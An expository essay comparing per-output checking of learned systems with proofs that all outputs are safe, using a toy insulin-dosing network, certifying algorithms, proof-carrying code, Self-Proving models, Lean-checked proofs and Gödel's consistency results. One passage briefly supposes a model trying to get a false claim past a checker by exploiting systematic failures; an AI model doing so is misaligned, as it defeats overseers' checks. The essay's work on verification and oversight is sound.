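# Checking each output of a learned system versus proving that all its outputs are safe

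## The two questions and the terms they need

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. For most of its history, it dealt with programs that people had written line by line. A learned system, or model, is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. An overseer, which may be a person, another program or an institution, has to decide whether to use the model's outputs. The overseer can get assurance in broadly two ways, by checking each output before acting on it or by proving in advance that no output can be unsafe.

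Medicine already faces the choice between checking each output of a learned system and proving that all its outputs are safe. A prescription refill programme that uses AI started in Utah in early 2026, and AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the dispute it set off among doctors. Automated insulin delivery goes further, because the software sets doses all day. Suppose a model reads a patient's blood glucose and proposes a dose of insulin. We can ask whether this dose is safe, and we can ask whether every dose the model ever proposes will be safe. If every dose is safe then this one is too, but the safety of this dose doesn't show that the others are safe. An overseer may be able to judge each dose as it comes without being able to vouch for all of them.

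### A network as a function

Most learned systems today are neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph of simple operations on numbers. A typical node multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A popular choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A toy network with a single node can stand in for the dosing model:

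f(x) = max(0, 0.02x − 2)

Here x is a glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre and f(x) is a dose in units of insulin. A reading of 200 gives 2 units and a reading of 90 gives none. The weights are 0.02 and −2. These numbers are invented and are not safe to use for dosing. Large networks have billions of weights arranged in many layers, but they are also functions from numbers to numbers.

Training sets the network's weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs the network on examples, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats, often millions of times. The loss is usually an average over examples, so it can be low even if a few answers are terrible. According to *Formal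 methods + AI*, by Galois, a company that does research on formal methods, each run of a training algorithm tends to give a different model. A proof about the weights from one run therefore does not carry over to the weights from the next.

### Three claims

Write f for the model, x for an input and y = f(x) for the output. A specification P(x, y) is an exact statement of which outputs count as safe for which inputs. For the toy, let P require that the dose never exceed 5 units and that it be zero whenever glucose is below 70. Let X be the set of inputs the overseer cares about, say whole-number readings from 40 to 400, which makes 361 of them. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, that is, how often each reading turns up among actual patients. Then there are three things one might assert about the model:

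- The pointwise claim: P(x₀, f(x₀)). On this one input x₀, the output meets the specification.
- The universal claim: for all x in X, P(x, f(x)).
- The statistical claim: when x comes from D, the probability that P(x, f(x)) fails is at most ε.

The universal claim often appears in a slightly different form. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes it as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P is now a condition on the input alone (the precondition) and Q is a condition on the output (the postcondition). The precondition replaces X. Choosing it means making an assumption about the world, which determines the inputs the system receives. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) makes this assumption explicit by giving the verification procedure a model of the environment, along with the system and the property.

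Many models, including language models, pick their outputs partly at random. The simplest way to handle this is to treat the random seed as part of x, so that the universal claim also covers every seed. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead leave the model random and take the probability over both inputs and outputs. They call a model α-correct if it gives the right answer with probability at least α. This is the statistical claim with ε = 1 − α and "right" in place of "safe".

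The universal claim is the strongest of the three. If it holds, the pointwise claim holds at every x₀ in X, and the statistical claim holds with ε = 0 for any D that draws inputs only from X. If D also draws inputs from outside X, ε is at most their share. Little follows in the other direction. The toy passes all 311 checks at readings from 40 to 350, but the universal claim is still false because the toy proposes 6 units at 400. One such counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Passed checks prove the universal claim only when they cover all of X. That is easy with 361 readings, but a model that takes in a whole day of readings, one every five minutes, has 361²⁸⁸ possible inputs, a number with 737 digits.

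The statistical claim doesn't establish whether a particular output is correct either. Amit and colleagues imagine a student whose language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and who wants to know whether its answer to one question is right. The score doesn't guarantee that it is. In the narrow case where D gives x₀ a probability greater than ε, P cannot fail at x₀, since that failure alone would break the bound. This might help with glucose readings, but not with images or sentences, where exactly the same input rarely occurs twice. The bound also depends on D as well as the model. If 2% of readings in one clinic exceed 350, the toy model fails there 2% of the time. With the same weights, it fails 15% of the time in an emergency ward where 15% of readings exceed 350.

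*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of clinical trials, covers a small neural network that Pryor and colleagues built to replace a conventional insulin dosing algorithm. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.0317 units of the old algorithm's, and none deviated when glucose was below 70. The second result is a large number of pointwise facts about the doses in the comparison, though it is easily mistaken for a universal claim. A glucose history unlike any in the comparison could still produce a deviation. The 99% figure does not limit how far the remaining 1% of doses differed.

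### Proofs

A proof can cover X without testing every member. The toy's dose never falls as glucose rises, so the largest dose on the range from 40 to 350 is exactly 5 units, at 350. The dose is zero at 70, so it is also zero everywhere below 70. These two evaluations, together with the fact that the dose never falls, prove the universal claim on this smaller range, including its infinitely many fractional readings. Larger networks rarely compute functions that are this easy to analyze.

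Albarghouthi traces the method to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct by breaking it into single instructions, proving a lemma about each, and joining the lemmas together. Turing could prove that the program computed exactly the right function because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat or translating into Hindi, so Albarghouthi argues that proofs about learned systems have to aim at narrower properties. The toy specification is one of these narrower properties, since it rules out some dangerous doses but still permits many poor ones.

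A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so it can be checked mechanically. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that does this checking. Its small trusted core checks every step, regardless of whether a person, a search program or a language model produced the proof. Bugs elsewhere in the software can make a proof harder to write, but they should not cause the core to accept an invalid one.

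### Checkers, certificates and gates

A checker is a procedure that takes an input x, an output y and sometimes evidence w, and either accepts or rejects. It is sound if it never accepts an output that violates P, or does so with at most some small stated probability s. It is complete if, for every output that meets P, there is some evidence on which it accepts. A checker can be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Safety depends on soundness, but a checker that isn't complete will reject some safe outputs whatever evidence it is given.

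Soundness is a demanding property because it covers every case rather than the average. In Amit and colleagues' definition, the bound s holds for every input, every wrong output and every possible source of evidence, even one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the checker works. A test-set score is an average, so a checker that is right 99% of the time may still accept one particular kind of wrong answer every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that average performance can hide systematic failures, which a model trying to get a false claim accepted could exploit.

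So soundness is itself a universal claim: for all x, y and w, if the checker accepts, then P(x, y) holds. An overseer who relies on checks must still prove something about every case, but the proof is about the checker, which can be a few lines of ordinary code however large or opaque the network is.

"Sound" and "complete" also apply, with different meanings, to tools that judge a whole network over a set of inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls such a tool sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, links completeness to the absence of false alarms. If a tool is incomplete, its failure to prove a network safe is weak evidence that the network is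 unsafe.

The evidence w is a certificate when a checker can test it with less computation than it takes to find. For example, two factors are enough to show that a large number is not prime. Finding them may take very long, but multiplying them is quick. If checking took as much computation as solving, the checker might as well solve the problem itself. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, study ordinary programs that return a certificate with every answer, so that the user need not trust the program. Some specifications can be checked without a certificate, and checking the toy's takes only a couple of comparisons. A certificate can also belong to a model rather than an output, in which case it is a proof of the universal claim.

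A gate is an arrangement in which only accepted outputs take effect. *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results* (Bartsch and Goerigk, 2001) sets out the logic for a hand-built expert system used in railway engineering. The modified program runs the original, checks the result, and aborts if the check fails. If acceptance provably implies the specification, everything the modified program returns meets the specification, and the argument requires no assumption about how the original program works. With such a gate between the toy and an insulin pump, every dose that reaches the pump satisfies P, even though f breaks P on fifty of the 361 readings.

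Above 350, however, the patient gets no dose from the system, and P does not cover withheld doses. Bartsch and Goerigk openly accept this limitation in their tool. They set out to guarantee any result it gives, but do not try to show that it always gives one. For a pump, somebody has to decide what happens after a rejection. One option is to repair the output instead of refusing it. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) does this with a safety mechanism that corrects the doses of a learned controller.

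### Words that sound alike

Testing usually means running a program on chosen inputs whose correct outputs are already known. A pointwise check needs no known answer, only a way to decide whether P holds, so it works on any input the program receives. This difference matters a lot in practice. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt remark in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that known answers are often hard to get, since a program would hardly be needed if its answers were easy to get.

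Tests can also miss errors when they don't check a system under the conditions that matter. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) includes a small trained component that answers questions by following chains of statements over repeated loops of computation. When run until it settled, the component answered all 3,000 random cases correctly. But only its answer after a set number of loops counts, and that answer is wrong for chains of four statements. A proof check on the loop count rejected the component, which no number of additional tests would have done if they had all let it settle first.

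Monitoring means watching a system in use and recording or flagging what it does. A gate is a monitor that can hold back an output until it passes a check. A monitor that can only raise an alarm may report an overdose after a drug pump has delivered it.

"Certification" is the most likely of these words to mislead. To a regulator it means an authority's decision that a product may enter service, based on evidence that may include test records, development documents and sometimes proofs. A device can therefore be certified in the regulator's sense without having a certificate in the sense used above. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats mathematical provability as one contribution to confidence, alongside testability. It separates properties the designers build into the learning method from properties they prove about the finished model.

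"Verified" can also refer to how an output was produced. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses "verifiable inference" for evidence that an output came from the named model on the stated input. A dose of 50 units would pass this check if the right model computed it correctly, even if the dose were unsafe.

### Paying every time or paying once

An overseer must run a pointwise check on every use. If one check takes c units of work and a universal proof takes K, the proof takes less total work after K/c uses, provided the weights stay the same. Retraining requires a new proof, and changing the specification or widening X may too. The checker can stay the same when the model changes because its soundness doesn't depend on the model.

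Small error rates also add up over many checks. If a checker has an s of one in a million and 10,000 patients each receive 288 proposed doses a day, the gate would let through about three unsafe doses a day in the worst case, where every proposal is unsafe. The expected number is far smaller if unsafe proposals are rare, but knowing that they are rare requires a statistical claim about the model. A checker that never errs, like the comparison with 5 units, avoids the problem.

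Timing matters as much as cost, I would guess more in a hospital than in a code library.

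## Checking an answer without trusting the model that gave it

When an overseer has time to check an output before using it, the case for relying on such checks comes down to a short argument with two premises:

1. The checker is sound.
2. Only accepted outputs take effect.

If both premises are true, every output that takes effect meets the specification. Neither premise mentions the model f, so the conclusion holds whether f is a well-trained network, a badly trained one, a random number generator, or a program written to do harm. Premise 1 still needs a proof that covers every case, but the proof is about the checker, not the model.

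### A worked example

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Suppose a model receives 1071 and 462 and answers 21. As evidence it sends two more numbers, 7 and −3, which are supposed to satisfy

7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21

The checker divides 1071 by 21 to get 51 and 462 by 21 to get 22, both with no remainder. It then confirms that 3234 − 3213 is 21, so it accepts the answer.

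The divisions show that 21 is a common divisor, and the sum shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which is 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The same reasoning works for every pair of inputs. McConnell and colleagues prove this as a lemma in a few lines, which is the whole soundness proof.

If the model outputs 42, the checker rejects it because 42 divides 462 but leaves a remainder of 21 when it divides 1071. The answer 7 is harder to catch because it divides both numbers. To get it accepted, the model would need whole numbers a and b with 1071a + 462b = 7. None exist, because every number of that form is a multiple of 21, so no amount of computing power will find them. Even a checker this small needs a careful proof, because without a requirement that the answer be positive it would accept −21, which divides both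 numbers and equals 3 × 1071 − 7 × 462.

The numbers 7 and −3 come from Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21. Working backwards gives 21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462) = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071. The overseer doesn't need to know any of this, or even that suitable numbers always exist. Their existence matters for completeness, because if they didn't always exist, the checker would have to reject some right answers.

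### From program checkers to proof-carrying code

Computer scientists developed this approach for ordinary software long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) studied checkers that work with an unmodified program and don't require a certificate from it. Such a checker receives an input x and the program's answer, and may run the same program on other inputs to test whether the answers are consistent. With high probability, it passes a program that is correct on every input and reports a bug if the answer on x is wrong. The result applies only to the answer on x in that run.

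Certifying algorithms require more of the program. McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in them to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms for graphs and geometry. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The test implemented a published algorithm that was known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug.

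The developers then changed the program so that it justifies either answer. If the answer is "planar", the program also returns the order of the lines around each point. The checker uses this order to count the points n, the lines m and the regions f, and for a connected graph it tests Euler's formula, n + f = m + 2. If the answer is "not planar", the program returns a part of the graph that has the shape of one of two small graphs, neither of which can be drawn without crossing lines. The first certifying version was much slower than the original on large graphs, and the developers took some time to find one that was equally fast.

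McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also show that any deterministic program that already has a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. This does not help much with a neural network, because the overseer lacks a correctness proof.

Compilers offer a clear comparison between proving a whole program correct and checking each of its outputs, because researchers have done both. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking each translation after the compiler had made it. An analyzer compares the source code with the machine code and produces either a counterexample or a detailed proof, and a very simple proof checker then checks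 the proof. They chose not to prove the compiler itself correct because even a minor revision would mean redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler. A proof about a neural network would likewise have to be redone whenever the network was retrained.

The alternative is to prove the compiler itself. In 2009 Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, reported on CompCert, which compiles most of the C language into code for a processor popular in aircraft. Leroy used the proof assistant Coq to prove this property of it:

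for all S and C, if the compiler returns C for S, then C behaves as S prescribes.

This is a universal claim about the compiler. For a validator, the program that compares S with C afterwards, the corresponding claim is:

for all S and C, if the validator accepts S and C, then C behaves as S prescribes.

Leroy then defines a new compiler that runs an unproved compiler, passes the result to a proved validator, and returns an error if the validator rejects it. This combination satisfies the first property and is formally as much a verified compiler as one proved line by line. The gate argument applies the same reasoning to a model instead of a compiler. Leroy recommends using a validator where it is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. CompCert's developers used both methods, proving most stages directly and using proved validators for some optimizations.

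Proof-carrying code requires whoever supplies a program to prove that it is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses it to let an operating system run untrusted code in its kernel, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the procedure. The code consumer publishes a safety policy. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer uses the code it received to work out what the proof must establish, checks the proof, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it passes, the altered code is still safe. So the consumer needs neither a signature nor trust in the producer. The output here is itself a program and the proof covers all its runs, which raises separate problems about what can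 be decided about programs in general.

### Where the premises can fail

A simple checker can be unsound when the conditions assumed in its proof don't hold. McConnell and colleagues give an example with shortest paths. A program reports the distance D from a starting point s to every other point in a network of one-way roads. The checker tests that D(s) = 0, that no road gives a shorter route to any point than D reports, and that every other point has an incoming road whose length, added to the D of the point where the road begins, equals its own D. If all roads have positive length, these tests prove that D is right. But suppose a road of length 1 leads from s to u, and roads of length 0 run from u to v and back. The program can report 0 for all three points and pass every test, because the road from v accounts for u's reported distance and the road from u accounts for v's. The true distance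 to both u and v is 1.

Formal proofs guard against slips like this because the author must state the condition. Rizkallah describes such work on checkers from LEDA in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*. Even with a proof, we still have to trust the processor that runs the checker and, usually, a compiler. One version of the Pentium chip divided some numbers wrongly because of an incomplete lookup table, and a checker that relied on those divisions could have accepted a wrong answer.

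For many claims, nobody knows a short certificate. One example is the claim that two graphs are different even if their points can be renamed. Checking every possible renaming would take far too long, but an interactive proof lets the checker test the claim by asking questions. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, randomly renames its points, shows the result to a prover, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a prover that can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they are the same, the renamed graph contains no clue, and any prover, however powerful, has a one in two chance of being right. The chance that it answers correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million.

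Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, built this kind of proof into a model checker, a tool that decides whether a hardware or software design has a given property. (Here "model" means a description of the design, not a machine-learning model.) They gave the prover up to 15 minutes per problem. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in four million. The solver ran on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker. I find these results encouraging because the long computation runs on the machine that nobody has to trust.

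The lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) cite the theorem that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Finding the answers to the checker's questions may still take impossibly long, though. The theorem also applies only to claims with an exact definition, which "this is good medical advice" doesn't have. For claims like that, the checker has to be a person or another model, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), where the checker is a trained network.

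The check is also only as good as the specification. Necula's main example is a machine-code routine that adds up the integers in a list. The safety policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return an integer. A routine that ignored the list and always returned 0 would also satisfy this policy. That is enough to protect an operating system's memory, but it doesn't protect a user who wanted the sum. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to the outputs of AI systems, including tax computation. It explicitly does not address whether the specification is right, and it also leaves out free-form prose and whether the inputs are authentic.

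A checker can accept an unsafe dose if its input is wrong. The specification P for the insulin model in the previous section forbids any dose when glucose is below 70. If a faulty sensor reports 200 for a patient whose glucose is actually 60, the model proposes 2 units and the checker correctly accepts, because P(200, 2) holds. The patient then gets insulin at a glucose level where P was meant to prevent it.

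Premise 2 depends more on engineering and people than on mathematics. A nurse who reads a proposed dose off the screen and gives it by hand bypasses the gate, as does a program that changes an output after the check but before it takes effect. Avni and colleagues require whoever acts on an output to first record a commitment to the question, the output, the proof and the version of the checker in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. This record makes it hard to claim falsely afterwards that a check took place, but it doesn't stop anyone from acting on an unchecked output.

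Even if both premises hold, the gate may reject too many good outputs to be useful. How many it rejects depends partly on the checker and partly on how well the model supplies evidence.

### Self-Proving models

Amit and colleagues train models to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker, the verifier V, that the answer is right. A person writes V and proves it sound. V may send queries to the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects. In the simplest version of their theory, each input x has exactly one correct answer, F*(x). V is sound with error at most s, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever prover it faces. V is also complete, meaning that some honest prover can always get it to accept F*(x).

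Both are worst-case guarantees, with no exceptions for unusual inputs. The model's own guarantee is an average. Its *verifiability* is the probability that V accepts, when x comes from the distribution D and y comes from the model:

ver = Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model]

A model is β-Self-Proving if this probability is at least β. The two kinds of guarantee combine in one line. V accepts either a right answer or a wrong one, so

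β ≤ Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong] ≤ Pr[y is right] + s

and therefore the model is right with probability at least β − s. If V accepts 96% of the time and s is 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can be right on every input and unable to prove any of it.

The difference between worst-case and average-case guarantees matters most when the inputs change. (The paper's conference version has this contrast in its title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).) If the model starts to receive inputs unlike its training data, its verifiability may fall sharply, and V will then reject most of its outputs. But the bound s doesn't depend on D, so V still accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s. An accuracy score measured on the old inputs doesn't limit errors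 on the new ones.

The bound s limits how often V accepts a wrong answer, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When s isn't zero, that share can be as high as s/β. If s = 1% and V accepts only 2% of a poor model's answers, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Retrying after every rejection also gives V more chances to accept a wrong answer from a bad model. The usual remedy is to repeat the questioning with fresh random choices and accept the answer only if the model passes every time, which makes s shrink very quickly.

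Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. One, *Transcript Learning*, uses records of conversations in which V accepted. The model learns to predict the prover's side of each conversation token by token, as a language model learns to continue text. Each update raises the probability of the recorded tokens, and Amit and colleagues prove that on average the updates increase the chance that the model reproduces an accepted conversation exactly. That chance is a lower bound on the verifiability, so increasing it raises the minimum verifiability the model can have. They also prove that the method reaches any desired verifiability 1 − ε, with a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof length and with 1/ε². This second proof assumes a concave training problem, which they acknowledge deep networks generally don't have.

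If an efficient honest prover exists, one can run it to generate the accepted conversations. Otherwise, one can sometimes choose the proof first and construct the problem from it. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but one can pick the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. However, problems made this way may differ from the ones users bring.

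*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* needs no recorded conversations. The model answers, V questions it, and the training program updates the weights only if V accepts. This increases verifiability directly, but a model can't learn if V never accepts its answers, so Amit and colleagues start with some Transcript Learning. They count reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method. However, a reward that compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer works well only during training. It can't be used to accept or reject answers later, when nobody has the correct answer.

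Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, with the same check as in the worked example, so s = 0. They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 pairs it hadn't seen.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
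| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Because s = 0, every accepted answer is right, and subtracting the last column from the middle one gives the share of inputs on which the gate would refuse a right answer. With plain Transcript Learning, this share is 38.5%. The model nearly always gave the right divisor but often got the two extra numbers wrong. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training data cut the share to 2.6%. These models also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training data had shown, so they were doing more than copying steps they had seen.

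Reinforcement learning was much slower. The run took four million updates and just over a month on one graphics processor, whereas each run in a set of experiments on intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The paper gives the final result as 78.3% in one place and 79.3% in another, and the starting point as either 40% or 48%. Either way, the run started from a weaker model than the one in the second row.

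I wouldn't read much into the absolute numbers. Euclid's algorithm solves this problem perfectly and supplies a valid proof every time, so nobody needs a neural network for it. The experiment shows that answering correctly and proving the answer are different skills, and that training a model to prove its answers can close most of the gap between them. A bigger limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model.

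### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics avoids much of this limitation because a single proof assistant can check proofs of very different statements. Amit and colleagues point out that models trained to write proofs for Lean already fit their definition. The input x is a formal statement, the output is the claim that it is a theorem, the evidence w is the proof, and Lean's core serves as V.

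The largest real cases of output-by-output checking are the AI proofs of 2026. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, along with a Lean version (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Both also have Lean versions, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

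Nobody had to certify the models that found these proofs. Nobody has proved that the models write only valid proofs, and it doesn't matter how many attempts failed first. The same models could later produce a convincing but wrong argument in English, and the accepted proofs would still be valid.

People still have to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement is the one mathematicians intended. For example, VP ≠ VNP implies that no reasonably small recipe of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign turned into a plus. If the formal definition of a recipe accidentally left out multiplication, the theorem would become trivial, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. The kind of number also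 matters. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

Changing one word can make a mathematical statement much weaker. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable in a pair fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that for every ε and δ greater than 0, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from systems where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. With "for some" in place of "for every", it would be a theorem that people proved years ago.

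A reader also needs to check the axioms, because Lean lets an author add new ones, and a file could assume its own conclusion and still pass. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and that list is usually much shorter than the proof.

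## How trained models differ from fixed formal systems

A proof assistant such as Lean implements a fixed formal system, with axioms and rules that people wrote down. Logicians have studied such systems for a century and know of a claim about arithmetic for which every case has a proof within a given system but the general statement does not.

### Each derivation and all derivations

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a formal system for reasoning about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms fix how zero, "add one", addition, multiplication and similar operations behave. PA also contains an infinite list of induction axioms, one for each formula φ (Artemov 2026, *Provability of Consistency*). The axiom for φ states that if φ holds for 0, and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, then φ holds for every number. A derivation is a formal proof from these axioms, and "PA proves X" means that some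 derivation ends in X.

PA is consistent if no derivation ends in 0 = 1. If one did, PA would be worthless, because the rules of logic yield every sentence from a contradiction. PA can express this question about itself because Kurt Gödel found a way to give each derivation a code number, which turns statements about derivations into statements about numbers. Write C(n) for "n is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1". PA might then prove either of two things:

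- Each case: C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, as separate theorems.
- All cases at once: the single sentence "for all x, C(x)", which logicians write as Con(PA).

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then for each number n, it proves that n does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction. Decoding n and checking the result line by line is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any such calculation as a derivation. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), the statement that no n encodes such a proof.

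PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers, but they also hold in structures that contain extra, "nonstandard" numbers, each larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an extra number meets PA's definition of a code for a derivation of 0 = 1. It doesn't correspond to any derivation that someone could write down, but "for all x" covers it and the axioms are too weak to exclude it, so PA can't prove that no x codes such a derivation.

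An inspector who checks derivations in Peano arithmetic (PA) one at a time will never encounter a nonstandard one. The inspector can confirm that a derivation does not end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line, without relying on Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. For the same reason, a gate that checks each output of a model can work without a proof about the model itself.

The inspector's assurance is narrow, though, because the inspection looks only for 0 = 1. If PA were inconsistent, it would also have derivations of 2 + 2 = 5, and these would pass. The theorems C(0), C(1) and so on are not evidence that PA is consistent either. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, points out that an inconsistent theory would prove them too, since it proves everything.

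### Selector proofs

Gadsby gives an example of how little it means for PA to prove every case. ZF, the standard theory of sets, is far stronger than PA. If ZF is consistent, PA proves for each number n that n does not encode a ZF derivation of a contradiction. But PA cannot prove that it can do this for every n, because that depends on ZF being consistent.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines something between proving each case and proving the general sentence. A *selector proof* of a series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has two parts:

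- The selector s is a mechanical procedure that takes any n and returns a derivation of F(n).
- The verifier v is a single finite derivation, in PA, of the sentence "for all x, s(x) is a derivation of F(x)".

This resembles a certifying algorithm with a proof that it always finds a certificate. Artemov argues that mathematicians use selector proofs all the time without naming them. For example, a textbook shows that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by giving a formula for the product's coefficients. For any two polynomials, one can then prove in arithmetic that the formula gives the right product.

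PA has a selector proof of its own consistency. The natural argument for consistency is that the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA can't express this argument for all derivations at once because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of PA defines truth for every formula of PA. But PA can express it up to any fixed level of complexity n, using a formula Trₙ that defines truth for formulas up to that level. Complexity here roughly counts how often "for all" and "there is" alternate in a formula.

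Each derivation D is finite, so its formulas have a highest level n. The selector finds n and writes a proof that the axioms in D satisfy Trₙ, that every rule preserves Trₙ, and that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it. So 0 = 1 does not occur in D. Trₙ is an invariant, meaning a condition that every permitted step preserves. Gödel's theorem rules out proving this result for all derivations with a single invariant, but it allows a different invariant for each derivation.

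In the 1920s David Hilbert asked for proofs that use elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols to show that formal mathematics is consistent. Most logicians think that Gödel's theorem ended this programme, at least in its original form. Artemov disagrees, and argues that Hilbert cared only about actual derivations. On his reading, Hilbert transformed any given derivation into a form that shows it is harmless, then proved that the transformation always works. That is a selector proof, and its goal is not to prove Con(PA). Artemov doesn't claim that Hilbert described his method in these terms.

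### Does this count as proving consistency?

In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, Chow (2019) calls a view like Artemov's tenable but not new. Chow thinks it never became mainstream because people hesitate to count a scheme with infinitely many instances as a finite proof. The verifier partly resolves this concern, because the selector and verifier together are a finite object that a machine can check.

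The step from "s(n) is a derivation of C(n)" to C(n) itself is harder to justify. Someone who doubts PA has no reason to accept a sentence just because PA proves it. Artemov concedes that the value of the proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory, but he claims that someone who trusts PA needn't trust anything further to establish its consistency.

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a different objection on a mailing list in April 2019. It uses a selector that first checks whether n is a derivation of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the selector writes out the calculation that proves C(n). If it is, the selector derives C(n) from the contradiction. Either way it returns a derivation of C(n), even when C(n) is false. A weak part of PA can verify that such derivations always exist, both for PA and for the inconsistent theory made by adding 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom.

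In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had misread the proposal. Heck answered that the proof in Artemov's paper was only an informal version of the statement under attack. In a later paper, Artemov accepts that the trick selector fits the formal definition, but he calls its output a fake proof and leaves people to judge which arguments are genuine.

Grobner tries to write the difference into the definition by requiring a proper selector to extract the finite set of axioms that D uses and work from a proof that this set is consistent. Grobner shows that ZF also has a selector proof of this kind. However, the theorem covers every extension of PA whose axioms a machine can list, including inconsistent ones such as PA with 0 = 1 added, so people still have to judge whether the axioms are believable.

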